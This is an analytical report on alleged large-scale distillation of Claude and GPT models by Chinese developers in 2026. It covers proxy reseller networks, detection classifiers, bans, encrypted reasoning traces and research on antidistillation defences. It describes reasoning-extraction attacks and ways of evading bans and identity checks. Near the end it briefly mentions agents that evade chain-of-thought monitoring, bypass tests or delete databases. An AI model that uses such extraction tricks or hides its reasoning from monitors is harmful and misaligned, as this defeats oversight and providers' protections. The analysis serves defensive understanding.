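Johnson's account connects only Moonshot with the July activity. This leaves a gap in the public case about Z.ai, because the person Reuters quoted in November blamed OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's. The NSA, CISA and FBI partly fill that gap by stating that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also name a model in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series. This would fit Anthropic's description of a second American developer whose model solved the cybersecurity challenges, though that developer may not have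 been OpenAI.

### How far outsiders can rely on the attributions

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on what happened on its own servers, where it can count requests, see which accounts sent them and read them. A request to clean someone else's copy of Claude's reasoning is hard to mistake for ordinary use. Unless Anthropic made up the evidence, it therefore seems close to certain that a large operation was harvesting Claude's reasoning in June.

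Anthropic wrote in September that it had attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", but it did not explain how it had tied the 273 accounts to Z.ai. In February it had briefly explained its attribution for each developer it named. With MiniMax, for example, it checked the timing of the requests against the company's public product plans.

Anthropic states that Z.ai employees switched to other models because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. It probably learned their reasons from the requests themselves, since internet addresses and payment records would hardly reveal them. Anthropic also says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. An engineer who does that will tend to paste in file names, internal addresses and comments. If Z.ai's engineers worked in the same way, Anthropic's attribution could be very reliable.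 This is an inference, though, and nobody outside the company can examine the evidence.

In the same report, Anthropic's account of a network of fake dating apps lists web domains, a network address and the names of the apps, which other investigators can look up. The report gives no comparable details for the distillation cases. Anthropic may have thought that such details would help the developers avoid detection next time. That is a reasonable concern, but without the details readers have only Anthropic's word.

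Traffic is more likely to be attributed to the wrong developer when developers share infrastructure. Anthropic says that when it banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anyone counting exchanges by account would credit one developer with another's traffic. Anthropic evidently noticed the overlap, but it does not say how it divided the requests or how many it could not assign to anyone. Such an error could change the totals considerably without making the basic accusation false.

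Both accusers have something to gain, since Chinese models compete with theirs on price. 葉 put the running cost of GLM-5.2 at about a sixth of that of American closed models. Anthropic urged Congress in a June letter to do more to prevent distillation. A company in this position has an incentive to choose the largest defensible number and the most alarming description, such as "attack" for sending a chatbot many questions. It has less incentive to invent a campaign from nothing. Anthropic's report also contains embarrassing admissions that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning succeeded and that Alibaba came back through new accounts after a ban.

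The US government's confirmation is probably not independent evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hard for the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The three agencies may well have had their own intelligence, but their advisory does not distinguish it from what the companies told them.

The advisory also contains at least one clear error. The NSA, CISA and FBI list a dozen or so models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so DeepSeek could not have used them in that period, let alone for the original R1, which it released in January 2025. DeepSeek may have distilled both models for later versions, but the agencies were careless about dates, which are essential to any claim about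 which model was distilled from which.

In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. According to a summary by the security company Aviatrix, officials alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch between several means of access to avoid detection. Moonshot denied the allegation. The advisory repeated it in September, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but it gave no count and no method specific to K3.

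Anthropic's September account only partly supports this claim. It supports the claim that Moonshot used a network of false accounts to collect Claude's reasoning for training. But the model it names is Opus, which received the vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on, and it does not mention Fable in connection with Moonshot. The White House could still be right, because Fable was on general sale and Anthropic may have given officials more information than it published. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably distilled Claude in mid-2026, but it is unproven that Fable contributed much to K3.

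Unusually, outsiders could test the claim that Moonshot passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. A Moonshot customer who kept records of enough prompts and responses could compare the responses with Claude's and with those of the published Kimi models. Outsiders cannot test the claims about Z.ai this way, because the alleged requests came from Z.ai's own researchers.

China's government has responded in general terms. On September 9, the day after the advisory, a commerce ministry spokesperson called the American allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese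 companies. The exchange came ahead of planned talks, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The point about American developers is fair but limited. Elon Musk has confirmed in federal court that his company xAI "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, according to 葉. But defending distillation in general does not answer the specific claims about false accounts and customers' private data, and Anthropic published most of those claims a day after the ministry spoke.

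Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in June. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 5% in a day after Anthropic's accusation. The article quotes Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies in September.

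## How the companies find and block accounts

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of fraudulent accounts, Alibaba switched to its second. Such accounts usually belong to a proxy service, a reseller that forwards requests from users the model's maker does not serve. As long as the service has other accounts, a ban does little to disrupt its customers' access.

The operators register accounts in bulk with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from companies. When a customer in China sends a request, the service's software picks an account, forwards the request through a server abroad and returns the answer. According to the Center for a New American Security, two open-source Chinese programs, One-API and New-API, manage the keys, handle billing and distribute requests, and an unusually large share of the servers running them is in Hong Kong and Singapore.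 Storefronts on the shopping platforms Taobao and Xianyu sell the access, and the top Claude reseller has made more than 50,000 sales.

Most of this traffic is unrelated to distillation. Students, programmers and hobbyists use the same services for code and translations, and their requests hide those from people collecting data for distillation. The operators also plan for bans, and one large service, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses.

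That cost may be small. Anthropic's June letter to senators described about 1,150 exchanges for each of Alibaba's fraudulent accounts. If a replacement account cost $5 (an assumed price), bans would add less than half a cent to the cost of each exchange. If Anthropic caught each account after 90 exchanges, bans would add nearly six cents. How quickly a company finds accounts therefore matters at least as much as how many it bans.

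### Region, ownership and payment

The first barrier is the rule on who may be a customer. Anthropic excludes users in China and Chinese-owned subsidiaries, and can check a customer's network address, billing address and corporate ownership. Users can get round the first two checks with a foreign server and a false identity. Ownership is harder to check because a shell company, like the one Anthropic links to MiniMax, need not disclose its parent.

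On November 20, 2026, OpenAI added a rule that resellers, meaning anyone who runs a service connecting third parties directly to its models, need prior review and approval, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Developers who build OpenAI's models into a feature of their own app do not need approval. A reseller could presumably pose as such an app, but the rule makes enforcement easier because OpenAI can ban an unapproved reseller without proving that anyone trained a model on the answers.

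Payment and network records can link accounts that look unrelated. Anthropic noticed in February that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times, as if someone were balancing the load between them. Alibaba's first pool of accounts was better disguised, with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections.

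Blocking suspicious servers is a poor substitute. The Center for a New American Security notes that the same infrastructure carries legitimate business traffic, and that operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update the blocklists. Stolen keys are an even harder problem, because the account's payment history and ownership are genuine and banning the account hurts the victim.

Both companies have tried to make new accounts harder to get. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Around November 2 OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share one device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. This limit stops the crudest operators, but an operator with many virtual cards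 would mainly pay more per account.

### Finding a campaign among honest customers

A proxy service can disguise who sent a request and from where, but it can't hide the prompt, which the model needs in order to answer. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers, models trained to sort requests, to look for signs of distillation in the prompts. It gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a prompt is innocent on its own, but it becomes a sign of distillation when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

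Collectors can vary the wording and spread their requests more thinly. Moonshot used several types of account and several access routes, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Honest customers can also look like collectors. For example, a company testing its own chatbot may have Claude grade thousands of answers against one rubric. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the common methods of extracting reasoning all have benign uses.

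Even an accurate classifier has trouble when collectors are rare. Suppose that a company has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to collectors, and that its classifier judges 99% of each group correctly. These numbers are invented, but they produce the following result:

| Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectors | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Honest customers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

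Only 990 of the 10,980 flagged accounts, or 9%, belong to collectors. If the company banned every flagged account, it would lose about ten honest customers for each collector it blocked.

Evidence from several accounts is much stronger. Suppose that payment and network records sort all million accounts into groups of 20, each under one operator, so that collectors run 50 groups and honest customers run 49,950. The company now bans a group only if the classifier flags at least five of its accounts. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening to an honest group is

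$$\sum_{k=5}^{20} \binom{20}{k} (0.01)^k (0.99)^{20-k} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

The company should then expect to ban about 0.07 honest groups, most likely none, and to catch nearly all 50 groups of collectors. Even if collectors disguised their prompts so well that the classifier flagged only 30% of their accounts, pooling would still let the company catch about three-quarters of their groups.

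In practice, though, the classifier's errors are not independent. If an honest company runs the same unusual job from 20 accounts, the classifier will probably make the same mistake about all of them. The groups can also be wrong if the records used to form them are inaccurate. And because a proxy service mixes collectors and ordinary users in one pool, pooling can show that accounts belong together without showing that everyone using them is distilling.

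### Banning whole networks

Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to a specific organisation before it acts, so that it can ban them together. Banning them one at a time would show the operator which accounts had been discovered and leave the rest working. But the operator can keep collecting answers while Anthropic investigates. Anthropic may have become faster. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), the company said in its October update that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some within two hours of their starting. At the average pace of the accounts in Z.ai's alleged June campaign, an account could complete about 90 exchanges in two hours.

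OpenAI published its own enforcement figures in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20. According to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), OpenAI had detected several unauthorised campaigns during the year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a significant increase over the summer. Like Anthropic, OpenAI removes linked accounts as a group.

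In its busiest weeks, OpenAI may have removed about as many accounts as Alibaba's spring campaign against Claude used in six weeks. This is a serious effort, but the number of bans does not measure how much distillation the company prevented. The number could rise because detection improved, or because collectors opened more accounts or replaced banned ones faster. OpenAI did not publish how many answers collectors obtained before the bans, or how often it blocked honest requests by mistake.

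Some honest customers seem to have been banned. On November 8, users on social media complained of a wave of ChatGPT bans. 机器之心 found that the complaints came mostly from people who had resold free credits, shared accounts, or turned OpenAI's coding tool Codex into an unofficial API, but also from some who said they had only used their accounts themselves. OpenAI had not explained the bans, so any link to distillation is a guess. It had earlier mistakenly banned a security researcher for reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

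Identity checks can resolve doubtful cases without an immediate ban. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. The check takes an honest customer a few minutes, but an operator with thousands of accounts has to find a plausible person for each one.

Operators can also buy their way past identity checks. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), a newsletter on the legal and security site Lawfare, reports that intermediaries make fake documents. If these fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person. The checks confirm that a person exists, but they can't show who will use the account afterwards. Stricter checks for everyone would also drive away customers. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee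 in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

### Sharing what each company sees

A collector can split its requests between OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Amazon's cloud. Each company then sees only part of the campaign, perhaps too little to recognise it. In February Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later began exchanging information on distillation. OpenAI confirmed in November that it shares indicators with other providers.

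The Frontier Model Forum supports some information sharing among its members. The Center for a New American Security wants it to also run a database of hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two members that upload matching hashes have probably received the same prompt, and they can learn this without showing each other a customer's text. Collectors could defeat exact matching by changing a word, so the database would need hashes that stay similar when the text is similar. It would also miss prompts sent to non-members, which included Elon Musk's xAI when the think tank wrote in June.

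Distillation campaigns are harder to find when they run through cloud providers. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share users' inputs and outputs with the models' developers, so Anthropic may be unable to see a campaign there. Amazon could look for one, but it has less reason to, since it earns money from many developers' models and does not depend on Claude staying ahead. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which let programmers use many companies' models through one connection, can also hide the original customer from the model's developer.

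The companies also have legal reasons to be cautious about sharing information. They may worry about antitrust rules when they exchange it with competitors, and the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. The act has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights and property, but it is unsettled whether the exception covers sharing across an industry. The Center for a New American Security therefore asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance permitting companies to exchange account details, network origins and hashed prompts.

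### What the US government added

In a memorandum issued on April 23, NSTM-4, the White House's science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate distillation on an industrial scale. It promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the culprits accountable, but the government would only share information, help develop best practices and "explore" ways to punish foreign distillers. According to Anthropic's account in June, Alibaba's campaign began the day before the memorandum and continued for six weeks after it.

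Congress considered a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible for distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on April 22. It had apparently not become law by November 20, when OpenAI still called for legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities.

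The Commerce Department's Entity List does little to stop distillation, because it restricts exports of controlled items and the department does not count answers from an API among them. Z.ai had been on the list for about 17 months when it allegedly ran its June campaign against Claude. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the department planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. The administration did not go through with it, because it wanted to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, but a listing might have left DeepSeek's access to American models intact anyway.

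By July, officials were threatening Chinese companies with sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Companies can use the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (AA26-251a) to learn what to look for, but it doesn't prohibit anything.

The president may be able to act against distillers without a new law. The Center for a New American Security proposed using existing emergency powers to bar American companies from serving named distillers. Sanctions would apply first to the resellers and, if the distillation continued, to the Chinese developers. Just Security, a national security law site, also called for a phased use of existing legal powers. The obstacle to such action is at least partly diplomatic.

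Companies can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Azure. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain, which suggests that shutting down the trade through the courts would be hard.

### Can blocking beat a market?

Tom Uren, who writes the Lawfare newsletter, argued in July that the American measures would have limited effect because distillation is only an offshoot of a large grey market. Professors, students, developers and hobbyists pay for access to American models, and their money supports specialists who register accounts, receive verification texts, take Chinese payments and fake identities. If an American company adds a check, someone in this market can make money by defeating it, even if no AI lab is buying.

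Uren's best evidence that bans have not made access scarce is that Chinese users could get Claude for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can afford these discounts partly because they use free sign-up credits and divide one subscription between several customers. They also sell logs of their customers' exchanges to Chinese AI developers, the kind of data that SenseTime allegedly bought.

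Uren thought that only extreme restrictions would work. The US government had briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls probably would have prevented Chinese companies from distilling the models, but only by keeping almost everyone else from using them too. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the controls. Uren thought penalties against particular Chinese companies were more promising, but doubted that the US government would risk its wider trade relationship with China to impose them.

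The companies say they can make distillation less worthwhile without eliminating the resellers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that there was a technical way to address the problem, though his company was also pressing the government to act. OpenAI's stated aim, as summarised in 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), is for distillers to get less material, pay more for it and make slower progress, which would be much easier to achieve than closing down the market.

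Uren seems right about access but less convincing about what developers can do with it. Purchased logs contain whatever the resellers' customers asked, which may be useful for everyday coding but is unlikely to cover a developer's hardest training problems. The logs' quality is also uncertain, because some resellers charge for a leading model and secretly use a cheaper one. Developers also cannot use old logs to grade a student model's new attempts during reinforcement learning. To cover the hardest problems or grade new attempts, a developer has to send its own requests in large numbers, which is the traffic pooled detection is best at finding.

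Blocking also costs the companies money, because distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic said in October that it had given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing them, and that distillers would move to less protected models unless other developers put up similar defences. Z.ai's researchers had allegedly made such a move after giving up on Fable. A Chinese developer that lost access to Claude could therefore distil another American model instead, perhaps with little delay if that model was nearly as good.

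## How the companies protect reasoning and outputs

A collector can save thousands of answers before a company finds and bans its accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also try to make each answer less useful as training data. They focus on the reasoning trace, because a student model learns more from a trace than from the answer alone.

### Summaries and encryption

The simplest protection, which both companies use, is to show customers a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the full trace. Suppose a model spends 4,000 tokens on a software bug, tries two repairs that fail, works out why, and finds a third that succeeds. A summary might give the cause and the successful repair in three sentences. That is enough for most readers, but a student model trained on it learns little about how to notice that a repair is going wrong.

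Hiding the trace is harder when the model works as an agent. The model reasons, sends the customer's program a command to run, and reasons again once it has the result, perhaps hundreds of times. It needs its earlier reasoning to continue sensibly, and the customer's program sends the conversation back to the company with each new request. The program therefore has to send the trace along with the conversation, or the company has to store the trace and look it up.

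Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes an encrypted "thinking block" that the customer receives, cannot read, and returns with the next request. Anthropic's September report describes a "thinking signature", a reference that the company's servers use to find the raw reasoning trace. In both descriptions, the model can use its earlier reasoning, while the customer's program handles only unreadable text.

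Encryption protects the trace while it is outside the company's servers. But the model has to read the trace unencrypted, and a collector may try to get the model to repeat it, as in the July campaign against OpenAI. Both companies have therefore restricted when a model may read old reasoning and added checks on what it then writes.

### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Anthropic introduced what it calls preserved thinking with Claude Fable 5.1. When a developer sends a thinking block back, Anthropic's servers check that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and the earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block. If anything has changed, the request fails with an error. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, and Claude then answers without them. Anthropic introduced the check because distillers commonly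 alter the earlier part of a conversation when they try to extract reasoning.

The rule at first covered only API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, the group in which Anthropic saw the highest concentration of abuse. For those accounts, it applies to Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every API account, including those on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Covering the cloud accounts helps because Anthropic may be unable to see a campaign there itself.

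OpenAI introduced its equivalent with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's system discards all the reasoning that follows an altered message, while Anthropic's returns an error by default.

Both companies also stop models with weaker protection from reading newer models' reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's reasoning blocks and those of several other models, but no other model can read theirs. Without this rule, the newest model's reasoning would be only as well protected as the weakest model able to read it.

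On some models, including Fable 5.2, Anthropic also limits each block to the account that created it and accounts linked to it. Collectors who lose an account then cannot move its conversations, with their reasoning, to a new one. The rule also protects honest customers who share transcripts, because a trace may contain private information that they cannot see.

### Scanning for leaked reasoning

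OpenAI uses attacks that worked in the past to train its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. It also runs one classifier on the customer's input to detect extraction attempts and another on the model's output to stop reasoning from leaking. The output classifier checks tool calls as well as answers. Reasoning could end up in the values a tool call passes to another program, such as a search phrase or a file's contents, without appearing in the answer.

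Anthropic uses a classifier with two stages. Wallstreetcn reports that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. This is a low rate, but an agent may send 200 requests during one task. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in that task would be

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$$

or 18%. In practice, the errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Most customers would then never meet one, while a company that often asks Claude to explain its methods in detail might meet several a day.

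Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. A collector who succeeds once in 100 tries therefore pays for the 99 failures too. Honest customers also pay when the classifier wrongly blocks their requests, which Anthropic acknowledges as a drawback, according to Wallstreetcn.

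### How well the protections work

OpenAI published a test of its protections on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It had six AI models attack its own models and try to extract protected reasoning. The attackers could see only what an outside customer sees, but they could change their approach in response to the replies. 日本時事新聞 gives these average success rates:

| Reasoning that the attacker sought | GPT-6 Astra, original protections | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated protections |
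|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If attacks succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker seeking reasoning from an earlier request would need about two attempts per success against the old model and 500 against the new one. For reasoning from the current request, the number would rise from about four to 111. These are large improvements, and testing with attackers that adapt is much better than testing with a fixed list of old prompts.

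The averages may still overstate how well the protections work. A collector can try many methods and then repeat the few that work, as one developer allegedly did with Claude after more than 12,000 trials. If one method in 500 worked reliably, 12,000 trials would turn up 24 of them, and the average would be a poor guide to how many of the next million requests succeeded. OpenAI would have to notice the successful methods and block them quickly. It keeps a record of successful attacks and tries them again whenever it updates its protections.

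The comparison also changes both the model and its protections, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from training, classifiers or the rule about altered conversations. OpenAI did not report how often requests were wrongly blocked, which matters because a system that refused everything would score 0%. The older GPT-6 Astra remained available, although OpenAI had begun adding some of the new protections to it.

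Internal tests can also miss flaws that outsiders find. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security firm Xint had extracted raw reasoning from OpenAI's frontier models.

Anthropic wrote in October that "early evidence" suggested a fall of 90% to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure counts extracted reasoning tokens, and 日本時事新聞 reports that it covers Anthropic's own platform. Because it comes from real traffic, the figure is more relevant than a laboratory success rate. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the reduction would look larger than it is if a collector used a method Anthropic has not recognised.

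Even a reduction of this size would leave a collector with some material. Z.ai's alleged ten-day campaign in June may have produced 4 to 10 billion tokens of cleaned reasoning, according to the rough estimate given earlier. A cut of 90% to 99% would leave between 40 million and 1 billion tokens. That would be too little for a developer that needed billions, but it might be enough for one that needed a small, well-chosen set.

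### How much a student loses without the trace

OpenAI also measured the effect of hiding the reasoning trace. It had Astra-class teacher models do programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries and final answers that customers see and the other on the exact traces. After supervised fine-tuning, both copies went through a light round of reinforcement learning.

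OpenAI then gave the students two cybersecurity tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. These are the scores, in percent, when each student could use the largest budget, about 520,000 weighted tokens:

| Test | Stage of training | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
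| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

The final score of the student without exact traces was about 27% lower on ExploitBench and 20% lower on SEC-bench Pro. The teachers' tasks were defensive, yet the student with their full reasoning was better at exploiting flaws, which supports OpenAI's argument that skills carry over from permitted work to dangerous work.

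But reinforcement learning helped more than the traces did. On both tests, the student trained on summaries did better after reinforcement learning than the student trained on exact traces had done before it. A developer that loses the traces therefore loses an advantage, but it can still improve if it can run reinforcement learning.

The advantage of training on exact traces also depended on the students' token budget. After reinforcement learning, with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the student trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. The exact traces probably taught the student to reason at length, so it ran out of tokens before finishing. Summaries might therefore be no worse than exact traces for a developer selling a cheap, fast model.

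OpenAI tested one student model with one training procedure, and says it will test others. The results in 日本時事新聞 do not include scores for the student before any training or for a student trained only on final answers. Without these scores, it is impossible to tell how much the student learned from the summaries. If it learned a lot from them, OpenAI could protect its models further by shortening the summaries.

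Anthropic got a similar result in programming. According to Wallstreetcn, models distilled from the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while models distilled from summarised traces scored 71.8%. That is a real loss, but a model that scores 71.8% is still useful for programming.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic about hiding traces. They point out that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, as if the developer would then stop training. In their experiments, some defences that looked effective at that stage failed after the student went through reinforcement learning. They also found that data easily available from current APIs improved students' reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. They conclude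 that a defence will probably fail if it reveals enough to reconstruct the trace approximately.

This conflicts with OpenAI's finding that the advantage of exact traces persisted after reinforcement learning. The results may differ because OpenAI did only a light round of reinforcement learning, and a longer one could have eliminated the advantage. OpenAI also trained its student model directly on the summaries, which is less effective than using them to reconstruct the missing steps. Both companies' experiments probably overstate how much a well-equipped competitor loses when it can see only summaries.

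### Changing the text itself

Some academic researchers have tried to let customers see a model's reasoning trace while making it less useful as training data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to use these methods.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher picks each token. Their method uses a proxy student, a model that the teacher's owner controls and that stands in for the unknown student. The owner works out the direction $g$ in which a small change to the proxy's parameters $\theta$ would most increase its errors on a set of test problems. For each possible next token $y$, the method then compares the proxy's probability $q$ before and after a small step $\epsilon$ in that harmful direction:

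$$\Delta(y) = \frac{\log q_{\theta + \epsilon g}(y) - \log q_{\theta}(y)}{\epsilon}$$

A positive $\Delta(y)$ means that the damaged proxy finds the token more likely than the healthy one does. Training on such a token therefore pushes a student towards the damaged version. If $p(y)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability, the method samples from an altered one:

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(y)}$$

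The owner chooses $\lambda$ to set how much to disturb the text. Suppose that the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, that their values of $\Delta$ are −1 and 1, and that $\lambda$ is 0.5. The probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually writes the token that was originally less likely. Over thousands of tokens, such choices produce a trace that still mostly makes sense but works poorly as training data.

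In *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk about the method on FAR.AI's site, the speaker showed results at a setting where the teacher still solved 80% of its problems. Training on the altered traces reduced the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. The traces were mostly reasonable but contained odd fragments, such as computer code in a word problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected that a collector could filter out some of these fragments.

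Another approach is to rewrite the reasoning trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) summarises two ways other researchers have done this. One instructs a language model to produce reasoning that is less suitable for distillation. The other changes tokens after the teacher model has finished, choosing the changes that most increase a proxy student model's errors. These edits need not affect the answer, but a customer who reads the trace gets an altered account of how the model reached it.

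Hartman and colleagues object that a method like antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical text, which annoys customers and alerts collectors. It also needs a proxy student, and the owner cannot know what the real student looks like. They propose changing only a few important places. If random noise of average squared size $\sigma^2$ disturbs the teacher's scores at $k$ positions, the expected difference between the altered and original distributions, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most

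$$\frac{k\sigma^2}{2}$$

If each disturbed token gets the same noise, disturbing 20 tokens of a 2,000-token trace gives a limit one hundredth as large as disturbing all 2,000.

Their method, TraceGuard, searches for words that often mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Wait" in "Wait, I made a mistake", and targets the sentences around them rather than adding noise. These sentences contain little of the solution but strongly influence what the model does next. Suppose a teacher model writes "17 × 4 = 78", then "Wait, I made a mistake", then "17 × 4 = 68". If the middle sentence is removed, the student model sees two different answers in a row and doesn't learn why the first was wrong.

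Hartman and colleagues report that students trained on TraceGuard's traces did worse than students trained on clean ones. The method alters the teacher's reasoning but not its answers, and it requires no proxy student. The mathematical support is weaker than the bound suggests, because the result for deletions assumes that tokens are deleted at random, while TraceGuard chooses sentences for their importance.

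Collectors can respond to all of these methods. *The Distillation Game* models the contest between a teacher that must stay useful and a student that gives more weight to the most valuable examples. Defences look much weaker against such a student than against one that trains on everything equally. Javaheri and colleagues recommend assuming that a collector will also add reinforcement learning, in which case a drop from 62% to 45% immediately after distillation may be temporary.

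Altered traces would also damage trust. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that weakened some of its answers, and customers disliked paying for those answers. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the safeguards might modify the prompt, shift the model's internal activity or slightly retrain it, and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, according to WinBuzzer (2026). WinBuzzer describes them as measures against distillation, but according to the text Willison quotes, Anthropic's distillation safeguards were already visible and the hidden ones concerned the use of Claude to develop competing models.

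### What customers lose

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers need to see the reasoning tokens they pay for. An agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. Someone who can read it may stop the agent before it deletes a database, rather than finding out afterwards from its actions.

OpenAI evidently agrees that traces are useful for this purpose. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the ability to monitor chains of thought a core goal of its research. It also warns that Astra-class models could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, so the trace would not be a complete safeguard for customers. It would still be better than no warning at all, but OpenAI withholds it from them.

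Summaries only partly replace the full reasoning. Hartman and colleagues note that they can leave out important steps or describe reasoning that never took place. A customer checking whether an agent meant to bypass a test needs to see the agent's original reasoning. Customers can still see its commands, file changes and test results, which for many purposes are better evidence than the agent's own account but are less useful for catching a bad plan before the agent acts.

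Summarising can also affect text that customers regard as part of the answer. Matrix's *Fable 5 as an agent* reports that, within hours of the model's release, Matrix's developers found that replies their agents wrote between tool calls had been replaced by summaries inside thinking blocks. They found the explanation in the user guide for Amazon's Bedrock service.

A better arrangement might be to let customers write a monitor that reads the raw trace on the company's servers and returns only a warning. The company would have to make sure the warnings did not leak the trace, but customers would regain much of the safety benefit without getting the training data.

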